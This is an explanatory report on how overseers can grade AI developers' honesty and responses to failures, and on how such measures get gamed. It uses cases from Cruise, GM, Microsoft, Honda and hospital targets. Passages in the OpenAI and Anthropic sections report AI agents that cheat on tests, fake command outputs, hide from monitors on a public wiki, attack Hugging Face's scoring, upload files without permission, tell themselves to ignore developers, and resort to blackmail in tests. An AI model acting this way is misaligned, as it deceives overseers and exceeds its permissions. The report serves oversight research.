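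The earlier evidence still has some value, since a new version usually resembles the old one. But how much of it still applies is a matter of judgement, and the developer has an interest in judging generously. An overseer can instead ask a developer to keep every past failure as a permanent test and run it on each new version before release, as Anthropic did when it ran its simulated exercises on newer Claude models. This practice, which software engineers call regression testing, takes few resources. It would probably have caught the return of Safari's old flaw in 2016. It wouldn't have helped Waymo in August 2025, because nobody had yet seen a car stop for a school bus and then drive on.

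## Honesty about what went wrong

Most of the evidence about speed, causes and recurrence comes from the developer, so an overseer needs to grade the developer's honesty too. The question "was the company honest?" is too vague to score as a whole, but it becomes easier if the overseer splits it into parts and checks each one against dated records.

### Six parts of honesty

Alder could be dishonest in at least six ways about the adult doses that its chatbot quoted to the father and eleven other parents.

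| Part | What an overseer would check | How Alder could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Telling those harmed | Did the people at risk get a warning they could act on? | It emails the parents a notice headed "Service update" |
| Telling the authorities | Did the regulator hear from the developer, and how soon? | It waits for the regulator to ask |
| Accuracy | Was each statement true? | It says one parent got a wrong dose when it knows of twelve |
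| Completeness | Did it include the facts that would change what people do? | It says, truthfully, that a pharmacist corrected the father's dose, but doesn't mention the other parents |
| Stated uncertainty | Did it separate what it knew from what it was guessing? | On Tuesday it blames a misprinted leaflet, which is only a guess |
| Open correction | When it learnt that a statement was wrong, did it tell the people who had heard it? | It edits its web page on Friday without saying so |

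Completeness needs its own row because a company can mislead people without saying anything false. For example, a parent who read only about the father would conclude that nobody else needed to check a dose.

A warning also has to be credible to the people who receive it. In 2023 hackers linked to China read email that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, reports that Microsoft emailed Congressman Don Bacon to suggest that he change his password. Bacon thought the email might be a fraud, and he learnt what had happened only when the FBI contacted him a month later. Other victims had ignored Microsoft's messages as possible spam, so the FBI decided to notify every account owner it could identify. Grading a developer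 on how many warnings it sent would miss this kind of failure.

### Cruise's missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to a law firm's findings that Cruise published in January 2024. Some of them briefed officials that day. They planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly.

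Cruise also omitted the dragging from two written reports to NHTSA. The reports, which are covered by NHTSA's *Consent Order* with the company, were due within one day and ten days of the crash. Both had to describe what happened after the impact, but neither mentioned that the car had moved again. Cruise first described the dragging in a report of 3 November, although it had sent NHTSA the complete video on 3 October, before it filed the first report. An overseer who checked only whether the regulator had the evidence would have found that it did.

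Cruise disclosed less to California's regulators. A staff member at the California Public Utilities Commission declared that Cruise had volunteered nothing and handed over the video on 19 October, in response to a request made two weeks earlier.

| Authority | Action against Cruise |
|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | Suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023 |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Fined it $112,500 in June 2024 |
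| NHTSA | Fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 and required regular reports for at least two years |
| US Department of Justice | Fined it $500,000 in November 2024 and deferred prosecution for three years |

The Commission fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which the company withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). Cruise had originally offered to pay $75,000.

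The fines totaled about $2.1 million, but losing the permits hurt Cruise far more. It stopped operating its cars nationwide. Its chief executive and another founder resigned, and it cut 900 jobs, about a quarter of its staff (SiliconANGLE, 2024). The injury alone would probably have caused some of this. But the Department of Motor Vehicles cited the failure to disclose as one of its reasons for suspending the permits, and the law firm attributed the suspension to a "self-inflicted wound".

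Cruise's engineering response was much better. A consultancy found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise changed the software and filed a recall in November. An overseer who graded only speed and diagnosis would have given Cruise good marks, which is a strong reason to score honesty separately.

Whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone is harder to settle. The law firm Cruise had hired interviewed 88 people and found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The firm's finding and the charge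 are hard to reconcile, although the firm concentrated on the briefings and the charge concerned Cruise's written report. California's utilities regulator had relied on the firm's report instead of investigating, SFist (2024) reported. A grader would do better to leave intent to prosecutors and compare what the company said with what it knew.

### Microsoft's uncorrected explanation

The hackers who read Bacon's email had used a Microsoft digital key that should never have left the company's systems. On 6 September 2023 Microsoft reported that one of its systems had crashed, that the key had ended up in the saved record of the crash, and that the hackers had probably found it there. Microsoft added that its technical investigation "has concluded".

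Soon afterwards, Microsoft realised it had no evidence that any crash record had contained the key. It admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that its explanation was inaccurate, but it didn't tell the public until 12 March 2024, 188 days after publishing the explanation. By then the Board had repeatedly asked about a correction. Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

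Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material", and it had some grounds for thinking so. It had described its theory as only the most probable one, and its later findings didn't change the number of victims. It had also investigated 46 hypotheses and cooperated fully with the review. The Board disagreed because customers had been using the explanation to judge their own risk. A company that doesn't know how intruders got in can't check whether it has closed the gap, so it can't promise that they won't return the same way.

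The same applies to any developer that announces a root cause. Suppose Alder tells pharmacies that a missing database field explains every wrong dose, and the pharmacies turn the chatbot back on. If Alder then finds a wrong dose for a medicine whose field was present, the pharmacies need to know that day, even if Alder has no better explanation.

### GM's unchanged part number

In the early 2000s a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that turned too easily. If a driver's key slipped out of the "run" position, the engine could stall and the airbags might not inflate. GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015.

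The same engineer authorised a stronger switch in 2006 but kept the old part number. Valukas (2014), a lawyer whom GM had asked to find out why its recall took so long, described what followed to the US Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*. GM's investigators believed that every model year had the same switch, so they couldn't understand why the accident data changed so sharply with the 2008 cars. When they asked the engineer, he said he had never changed the switch. In 2013, an expert working for somebody suing GM discovered the change by taking the switches apart and comparing them.

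Valukas's full report, quoted in Fortune (2014), describes the decision to keep the number as deliberate, but the engineer said under oath that he didn't remember making it. NHTSA also complained that keeping the same numbers had concealed information, according to HeraldNet's *House panel*, although a congressional committee found that the agency had itself handled the case badly.

An AI system's version name is the equivalent of a part number. Developers can change a chatbot's standing instructions, filters or surrounding software without changing the version name that users see. If Birch quietly repaired its chatbot in June, anyone who compared complaints from May and July would find an improvement they couldn't explain. Pharmacies still running the May copy wouldn't know it was dangerous. An overseer can prevent this by requiring a dated log of every change that might affect safety, including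 changes too small for a new version name.

### OpenAI and the wiki

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki for software developers as a message board, where they exchanged advice on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an independent group, found roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE. They published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

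The evidence that OpenAI knew earlier is strong but indirect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but it didn't disclose in its public statement when it had learnt of the episode.

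OpenAI may have been more open with some authorities than with others. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but did not say when. After the Hugging Face attack, US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked the company whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said it refused to answer.

OpenAI argued in its defence that the episode resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that AI companies have no clear standard for reporting such episodes. The Next Web accepts part of this defence, because the attack on Hugging Face affected another company's security, while the wiki posts could look like a research finding. It also notes that OpenAI had signed an EU code with reporting deadlines, though those reports go to authorities, not the public.

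The lack of a standard is a fair excuse for not knowing what kind of report to publish, but a poor one for staying silent when members of Congress ask directly. The omission also affected how people understood the Hugging Face attack. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI probably knew about the wiki when it published its full report on 26 August. Readers trying to judge whether the attack was a freak event would have wanted to know that other agents had organised themselves in much the same way on a public website.

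### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September OpenAI published reports on six more incidents, together with a procedure for reporting future ones. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, summarise the six:

- An unreleased model wrote notes for its own later use that included directions to ignore its developers' messages. OpenAI found 27 affected notes.
- In training, models tried to conceal mistakes and invented missing historical data.
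- A model looked for other people's leaked credentials, then made up earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones.
- In October and January, models uploaded files to public websites without asking the user.
- Models passed messages through an internal OpenAI system between training exercises that should have been separate.
- Agents shared a workbook through public websites despite instructions to use only local files.

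These disclosures are unflattering, and most of the incidents hadn't harmed any outsider enough to prompt a complaint. But OpenAI reported the oldest one eleven months after it happened.

Under the procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI's safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks, two of which have targets of six and twelve business days. The company may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, and it promises to favour openness when it isn't sure whether an incident matters. Legal and security obligations can still delay the details. An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case can appeal to senior leadership if colleagues disagree.

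So everyone who makes these decisions works for OpenAI. If executives did press staff to stay quiet about the wiki, an appeal to senior leadership might have gone to the same executives. The deadlines also leave out the cases that matter most to outsiders, because complex incidents involving third parties generally go on the slowest track, which has no fixed limit. The Hugging Face and wiki incidents both involved third parties. Some flexibility is reasonable because a victim may need time to secure its systems before anyone publishes details, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the victim.

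An overseer should also ask when the six days begin. If they begin when a team assigns a case to a track, OpenAI could take three months to classify an incident and still report it on time. The most useful evidence would be a confidential list of every flagged case, with the date an employee flagged it, the decision and the reason. An outside reviewer could then sample the cases OpenAI chose not to publish.

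### What outsiders could check about Hugging Face

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both independent research organisations, to examine the attack on Hugging Face. They spent a few days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including the models' unedited reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) sets out what their agreement with OpenAI covered. After this review and Hugging Face's own investigation, the main questions stood as follows.

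| Question | Who outside OpenAI could check |
|---|---|
| What did the agents do between 7 and 13 July, and why? | METR and Redwood |
| What happened on Hugging Face's systems? | Hugging Face |
| What happened inside OpenAI's systems before and after that week? | Nobody |
| How well did OpenAI investigate? | Nobody |
| Will its safeguards and planned repairs work? | Nobody |

On the first question, the reviewers at METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that their cheating would pass as honest work (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Most press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test, but the agents could already produce answers by cheating. A fix that only hid the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive.

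The reviewers also looked for signs that the agents had corrupted the evidence. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the output of their own commands, though all the fakes the reviewers saw were obvious trials. The reviewers found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original records for that week.

The gaps are just as important. The review didn't cover the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's 37-page report before publication, and they weren't tasked with checking its claims. The dates used to measure OpenAI's time to containment therefore depend mostly on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI also left out the instructions it had given the agents, which an investigator would want in order to find a cause.

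Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher quoted by Nolan, said that these terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. He compared it to investigating a plane crash after somebody has destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal objected that METR and similar groups depend on AI companies for future access, so they have to consider how much scrutiny a company will tolerate. Wider terms alone wouldn't fix that problem.

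Limited access was still much better than none, because without the review the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why its models attacked another company. The reviewers took no payment and listed what they had not examined. By comparison, GM gave Valukas unrestricted access to its staff and documents, and his team interviewed more than 230 witnesses, but he was working for GM. A grader should look for both wide access and independence, since a review can have one without the other.

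People may treat a narrow review as approval of everything the company said. An overseer can avoid this by giving credit only for the questions that outsiders could check. OpenAI would then earn credit for its account of the agents' behaviour but not for its account of its own decisions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader and includes access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents. METR could therefore find problems that Anthropic hadn't identified, which a review confined to one week could hardly do. Anthropic should get some credit for accepting that risk, but most should depend on what METR reports and how Anthropic responds.

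### What companies tell their investors

Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can face legal action for misleading statements, so an overseer might look for AI failures in their filings. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) took 307 incidents involving 21 listed companies from the AI Incident Database and searched each company's filings from the following twelve months.

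| Most specific disclosure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A legal consequence of it, without the incident | 3 |
| A general warning about that technology or type of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Only 84 of the 278 general warnings matched both the technology and the harm. The few specific disclosures mostly involved large sums or legal proceedings. GM, for example, reported an impact of about $478 million related to Cruise, more than 200 times what Cruise paid in fines. Companies made a specific disclosure or reported a legal consequence for only two of the 42 most severe incidents.

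*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a larger set of incidents and filings from more companies. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of 1,901 incidents. For half of the incidents, the company had never warned investors about that type of risk. Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. Alphabet, for instance, had warned investors about the kind of harm involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not about the kind involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

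None of this shows that the companies broke the law or lied. A chatbot's cruelty to one student is unlikely to affect Alphabet's share price, and securities law is meant to protect investors rather than students. Both groups of researchers used incidents that had already reached public databases, so they can't show how many others companies kept to themselves. Still, an overseer can't assume that a company had no failures because its filing mentions none.

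General warnings deserve no credit either, because a company gives up almost nothing by issuing them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research on cybersecurity, where companies' warnings were once associated with later breaches. That link weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to issue warnings regardless of their actual exposure. Specific disclosures can do more good. For example, injuries at American mines fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

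### Early and wrong, or late and right

A developer that speaks early may be wrong, but waiting for certainty may leave people in danger. Microsoft's response to a hack in 2023 had both problems. Its early advice suggested that the hackers were stealing credentials from victims' devices, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days needlessly collecting as many devices as it could. Microsoft also delayed contacting CISA until it could confirm more details.

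GM's delay was far more dangerous. Some of its staff had connected the ignition switch with the airbag failures by spring 2012, but GM didn't tell NHTSA until February 2014, although the law allowed only five working days. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, GM's staff held up the recall until they could "fully package, present, explain, and handle" the problem. Meanwhile, dealers kept selling used cars with the switch, and GM certified that the ignition systems met all safety standards. Even after the delay, GM got the scope of the recall wrong, and it grew from about 700,000 vehicles to more than two million within weeks. GM agreed to forfeit $900 million.

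The best way out of the dilemma is for developers to warn people even on weak evidence, but to tell them that the danger has passed only on strong evidence. A mistaken warning wastes some effort, while a mistaken reassurance leaves people in danger and leads them to stop looking for it. Microsoft's September 2023 explanation served as a reassurance, as did GM's public statement in 2005 that the switch posed no safety concern.

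Suppose Alder thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot is also quoting wrong doses for asthma inhalers. It should tell pharmacists at once to check those answers themselves. Four out of five such warnings will prove unnecessary, so an overseer who graded Alder on whether the suspected fault was real would usually punish it for a sensible warning.

A fairer score depends on whether a developer's statement matched what it knew at the time, including how sure it was, and on how quickly it corrected the statement for the same audience after learning it was wrong.

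| Statement | Did it match what the company knew? | Time from knowing better to an open correction |
|---|---|---|
| GM's assurance about the switch, June 2005 | Probably, because its engineers wrongly thought stalling was harmless | About 20 months |
| Cruise's first press statement, October 2023 | Yes, because staff had not yet learnt of the dragging | Cruise knew by the next morning but didn't update it |
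| Cruise's one-day report to NHTSA, 3 October 2023 | No | 31 days |
| Microsoft's explanation, 6 September 2023 | Only partly, because it had not found the key in any crash record | More than three months |

GM and Cruise would have kept a good score for their first statements if they had corrected them promptly. Anthropic would score higher on correction than either company because it openly withdrew part of its July explanation in September.

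A developer could score well on honesty by investigating as little as possible, since it would then have little to disclose, but it would score very poorly on finding the cause.

It can also be hard to say what a company "knew". The OpenAI leaders who handled the July incident didn't know what one of the company's teams had seen in May 2026, and at GM one engineer knew about the changed switch while his colleagues searched for an explanation. A workable rule is that a company knows something once the people responsible for safety, or for the statement, have learnt it. Under that rule, OpenAI's failure to pass on what the team saw counts against its detection and containment rather than its honesty. The rule doesn't excuse Cruise, because some of the people who briefed the regulators already knew about the dragging.

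## How each measure can be gamed

A developer games a measure when it improves its score without improving what the score tracks. Developers can game all four measures of response because they usually supply the evidence and gain from a good grade.

### Why measures fail once they matter

The economist Charles Goodhart concluded from Britain's attempts to control inflation through money supply targets that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains his reasoning, which is that people behave differently when they know what the data are for. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar observation about social statistics and added that using them for control also distorts the work they measure. He cited research on police departments that wanted to solve a higher share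 of crimes, where some burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to other burglaries, probably including some they hadn't committed.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the damage from targeting a measure depends on how far the measure can stray from the goal. The popular version of the law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is therefore too sweeping. If the measure is occasionally wildly wrong, chasing a high score can become useless or even harmful. A response grade would be wildly wrong if a developer handled 50 small failures well and hid a disastrous one.

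A measure can also fail when nobody cheats. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four ways measures fail, and only one involves deliberate gaming. In another, the measure correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Well-run companies may publish more postmortems, for example, but forcing a badly run company to publish them won't necessarily make it well run.

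*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed how a reward for one task can ruin another. In one of its examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The builder will do a certain amount of work even without a bonus, and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and detail. Under these assumptions, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality, because any such bonus would draw all of the builder's effort into speed.

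Suppose an engineer at Alder is content to spend 40 hours a week on failures. An overseer can measure how fast she closes cases but can't tell how well she looks for causes. The value of her week is the hours she spends closing cases multiplied by the hours she spends looking for causes.

| Reward | Hours closing cases | Hours finding causes | Value of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 | 400 |
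| Bonus for closing cases fast | 45 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus makes her work longer and improves Alder's times, but she no longer finds any causes. Real cases are rarely so extreme, because some work helps with both tasks. Good logs, for instance, let Alder stop a failure sooner and diagnose it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, there is more reason to reward the measurable task when doing it makes the other task easier.

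Their analysis also suggests two remedies. The first is for an overseer to check the repairs, so that it can reward speed more safely. Penalties for late completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can monitor quality. The second is for a company to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Alder could have one team contain failures as quickly as possible and another diagnose them without being timed.

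A hospital in England, for example, met a target for seeing new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. Bevan and Hood cite a parliamentary finding that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, though the true number is probably higher.

### Gaming the clock

A developer can shorten its time to fix by starting the clock late, stopping it at a partial fix, downgrading the severity of a failure to get a longer deadline, or never opening the hard cases. English health services did something similar in each case after 2001, when the government began to publish star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services. Managers with poor ratings risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood collected the evidence:

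- **Starting late.** Emergency departments had four hours to deal with each patient. Some made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of meeting the target.
- **Stopping early.** Hospitals had 12 hours to get an emergency patient into a bed. Some put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- **Changing the severity.** Ambulances had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. The share of emergency calls that services put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.
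- **Not opening cases.** Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, so many practices wouldn't book appointments further ahead than that.

Some of this variation was innocent, because it was unclear what counted as a life-threatening emergency and when the clock started. But inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. When they plotted the number of calls at each response time, unaltered records showed an uneven decline as the times got longer, while altered records had a spike at eight minutes.

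An overseer could plot an AI developer's fix times in the same way. A spike just before a deadline would justify investigating but wouldn't prove cheating, since people also hurry to meet deadlines. Emergency departments had a milder peak at four hours, and some had brought in extra staff while the government was measuring them. Patients treated during that period did get faster care, but the figures didn't represent the rest of the year.

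A patient survey provided another check on the official figures. Those figures showed that emergency departments dealt with 96% of patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

Auditors spot-checked waiting lists at 41 hospital trusts in 2002. They found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. An earlier investigation found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Four of the nine had identified the problem themselves, while the other five cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders.

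The targets still seem to have done some good. By March 2003, according to official figures, almost nobody in England had waited over a year for a planned hospital admission. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach had worked. Bevan and Hood are more cautious, because nobody audited the figures systematically enough to show how much of the improvement was real. A measure that some people game can still be better than none, but an overseer won't know how much better without checking the data.

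### The waiting lists in Phoenix

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wanted its hospitals to see patients within 14 days, and waiting times affected managers' awards and pay rises. The VA inspector general's *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (2014) compares the official record of 226 first appointments at the VA hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona, with what investigators found.

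| | Official record | Investigators' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 24 days | 115 days |
| Patients who waited more than 14 days | 43% | About 84% |

At least a quarter of these patients had received other care from the hospital in the meantime, such as emergency treatment, so the longer figure doesn't mean that everyone went untreated.

The system counted each wait from the date the patient wanted to be seen, and staff mainly gamed it by changing that date. Investigators interviewed 79 employees, and 30 admitted entering the wrong date, which could make the wait appear to be zero. Eleven had "fixed" waits of more than 14 days, or been told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

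Many other veterans' waits were never counted. VA OIG's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) reports that about 1,400 veterans were on the official waiting list, but that investigators eventually found over 3,500 more who were waiting without being on it. One internal report named 1,138 new patients who had waited an average of 200 days, of whom only 53 were on the list.

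The case came to light through complaints to the inspector general's hotline, mainly from two doctors, one of whom had retired. Investigators then interviewed staff, copied computers, and reviewed more than a million emails. They arrived at other VA hospitals without notice so that managers couldn't destroy records or coach employees. By August 2014 they had opened investigations at 93 sites.

Earlier warnings had achieved little. The inspector general had published 18 reports on scheduling problems since 2005, and two reviews by the regional director had found that Phoenix was breaking the rules. In May 2013 a senior official even waived that year's requirement for hospital directors to certify that they were following the rules. Audits can expose gaming, but they won't stop it unless somebody with authority acts on the findings.

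### Choosing a convenient cause

A developer can end an awkward investigation early by blaming a contractor, a junior employee or "a bug". Any of these explanations may be true. But even if xAI is right that someone changed Grok's instructions without approval, for example, a grader would still need to know why one person could make that change and why nobody caught it.

Honda's underreporting of injury and death claims shows that a technical explanation can account for only part of a failure. Carmakers in the United States must send the vehicle regulator, NHTSA, quarterly reports of claims that a defect killed or injured somebody. Honda (2014) acknowledged that it had reported 1,144 such claims between July 2003 and June 2014 and left out 1,729, so the regulator had received only about 40% of them.

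Some claims were missing because employees hadn't entered the date a written claim arrived, or because Honda's software couldn't match its code for a faulty part to one of NHTSA's. Honda told the regulator that these errors accounted for 431 missing incidents. It had also decided that a "notice" of a death or injury didn't include documents its own staff or contractors had sought out. That reading of the rule apparently accounts for most of the other 1,298 incidents, which made up about three-quarters of the total.

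Yet when Honda addressed whether the under-reporting was deliberate, it blamed "inadvertent data entry and computer programming errors", although it admitted elsewhere in the same document that it had misunderstood the law. In its settlement with Honda, NHTSA did not accuse the company of deliberately hiding claims, so this may not have been gaming. But a company that wanted to hide claims could use the same narrow definition, and the regulator would receive the same incomplete data.

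A Honda employee noticed a problem in 2011, and NHTSA raised the under-reporting with the company in January 2012. Honda did not start a full audit until September 2014. By then the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had accused Honda of failing to report two cases involving Takata airbags, according to The Truth About Cars' *Honda Admits Underreporting US Death, Injury Claims Since 2003* (2014). NHTSA opened a formal investigation that October, citing information about unreported airbag deaths and injuries (NHTSA, *Honda EWR Reporting*, 2014).

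Honda paid $70 million in fines, announced in January 2015 (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2015). Half was for the missing death and injury claims, about $20,000 for each, and half was for missing warranty and similar claims. Each $35 million fine was the legal maximum.

A company may also find the right cause and keep it to itself. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes firms that suppress forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. There is evidence of this in cyber insurance, and the proposal predicts the same for AI. NHTSA guarded against such concealment by requiring Honda to commission two outside audits, publish the findings and give up any right to withhold them as confidential legal advice.

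### Making a repeat disappear

A developer can lower its recurrence rate by defining the original failure so narrowly that nothing later matches it, as Alder could have done by blaming a single syrup's leaflet. A developer can also relabel a repeat failure, for example by calling a second wrong dose a "content quality issue", or open a new case for it because the chatbot has a new version number.

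AI developers can also train a model on the test that exposed the failure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar case from 1989, in which a South Carolina teacher gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. The pupils' scores would have gone up even if they had learnt nothing else.

Anthropic found that training a model on situations like those in a test can suppress bad behaviour in the test without preventing it in very different situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in one set of tests after Anthropic trained it on similar invented scenarios. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

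Training on examples of a failure can be a good way to repair it, but the developer should not then use the same examples as evidence that the repair worked. Alder's engineers can use the chatbot's old failures for regression testing, but an overseer should grade it on similar questions that Alder has never seen.

### Burying a serious failure

A developer can look open by publishing many harmless failures, which leaves readers less time for the serious ones. Suppose Birch publishes 200 reports of clumsy wording and one report of a child who went to hospital. A grader who picks ten reports at random has only a 5% chance of reading the hospital report. A grader who awards points for each report would give Birch a higher score for the 200 minor reports that make the serious one harder to find.

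Companies can disclose failures selectively without planning to. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, American firms disclosed mostly paperwork violations, perhaps because those were the easiest to admit. OpenAI's staff decide which of its own incidents to publish, so readers can't tell what they left out, even from a long list of embarrassing disclosures.

Outside evidence can expose gaps in what developers publish. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), a dataset from the research group Transluce moved the earliest known activity of misbehaving AI agents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. The paper recommends counting both the cases that developers contained and those they didn't. With that total, an overseer could at least see what share of cases a developer had published.

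### Counter-measures and what they cost

Each trick has a counter-measure, but none is free.

| Trick | Counter-measure | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the clock late | Start it at the first outside report | Doesn't cover failures that only the developer noticed |
| Stopping it at a partial fix | Pair speed with recurrence, and restart the original clock if the failure returns | The grade stays provisional for months |
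| Downgrading severity | Have outsiders rate severity without seeing the developer's rating | Reviewers need confidential details and often disagree |
| Leaving hard cases unopened | Protect whistleblowers and compare complaints with the case list | Investigators must check many vague or mistaken tips |
| Blaming a contractor, a junior employee or a bug | Preserve logs and let outsiders test the explanation | Storage, privacy risks and legal exposure |
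| Narrowing or renaming a failure | Audit a random sample of closed cases | Takes expert time and can easily miss a single bad case |
| Training on the test | Use hidden tests | Questions leak, so somebody must keep writing new ones |
| Burying a serious failure | Make the developer rank its worst cases, and audit the rest at random | The developer may rank them dishonestly |

Starting the clock from outside works best if the overseer also asks for the developer's own dates. The European Commission's reporting form, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, separates the dates when an incident started, was detected and ended. To hide a delay, a developer that reports all three has to invent a consistent story, which logs or customers' complaints may contradict.

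Measuring recurrence along with speed removes most of the benefit of a superficial repair. Suppose a developer blocks a bad answer after one day, the failure returns on day 40, and the developer removes the cause on day 45. Counting these as two cases gives repair times of one day and five days, while keeping the original clock running gives 45 days. Keeping the clock running also gives the developer a strong reason to claim that the second failure is unrelated, so someone else should decide whether it is.

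Random audits are good at catching repeated falsification. If Birch closes 200 cases a year and has falsified 20 of them, an auditor who checks 20 at random has an 89% chance of finding at least one. If it has falsified only one, the chance is 10%. An overseer should therefore check every severe case and sample the rest.

Bevan and Hood recommend keeping some details of the monitoring secret until afterwards, much as drivers may know where a speed camera is but not whether it is switched on. Overseers of AI could announce the general standards in advance but choose the cases, dates and test questions at random. A developer that didn't know the dates couldn't bring in extra staff for the week of the assessment. Only the sampling should be secret, because a developer could reasonably object to losing marks under a rule it had never seen.

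Logs are useful only if they are kept. Staff at the Phoenix VA destroyed printouts of veterans' requests after processing them, so investigators couldn't identify those patients or confirm that they ever got appointments. The later criminal investigation could draw on 365 boxes of preserved documents (VA OIG, 2017). An AI developer's logs may contain millions of private conversations, so keeping everything would create a serious privacy risk. A reasonable compromise is to keep test records for years and customers' conversations only briefly, unless somebody flags a failure.

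Whistleblowers can reveal cases that no sample would include because the developer never opened them, but their claims still need checking. One at the Phoenix VA hospital alleged that 40 veterans had died while waiting for care but gave investigators no list of names. The investigators found 40 deaths among patients on the official waiting list, then reviewed the cases of 3,409 patients and found that 28 had experienced harmful delays. Six of the 28 had died, but the investigators couldn't conclude that delays had caused the deaths. By August 2014, they had also received about 670 allegations about Phoenix and other VA hospitals.

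Inspectors are more likely to get tip-offs when they visit in person. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely leave without a useful hint from staff. An overseer that reads only what a developer submits gives employees no such opportunity.

Overseers may also prefer not to look for gaming. Bevan and Hood suggest that governments that have promised better results have little reason to search for evidence that the results are false. An AI regulator that wants to show its grading scheme works would face the same temptation, so a separate body should audit the data.

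### Whether failure counts are harder to fake

Failure counts are often easier to game than measures of response, because a developer can lower its count without forging any documents, by looking less hard for failures or making complaints harder to submit.

A response grade requires dates, a cause, a list of changes and later test results. Faking all of these takes more work than faking a failure count and usually involves more people, any of whom might talk. The details can also contradict one another. Inspectors could spot altered ambulance times because plotting the many separate times revealed a spike that a single total would have hidden.

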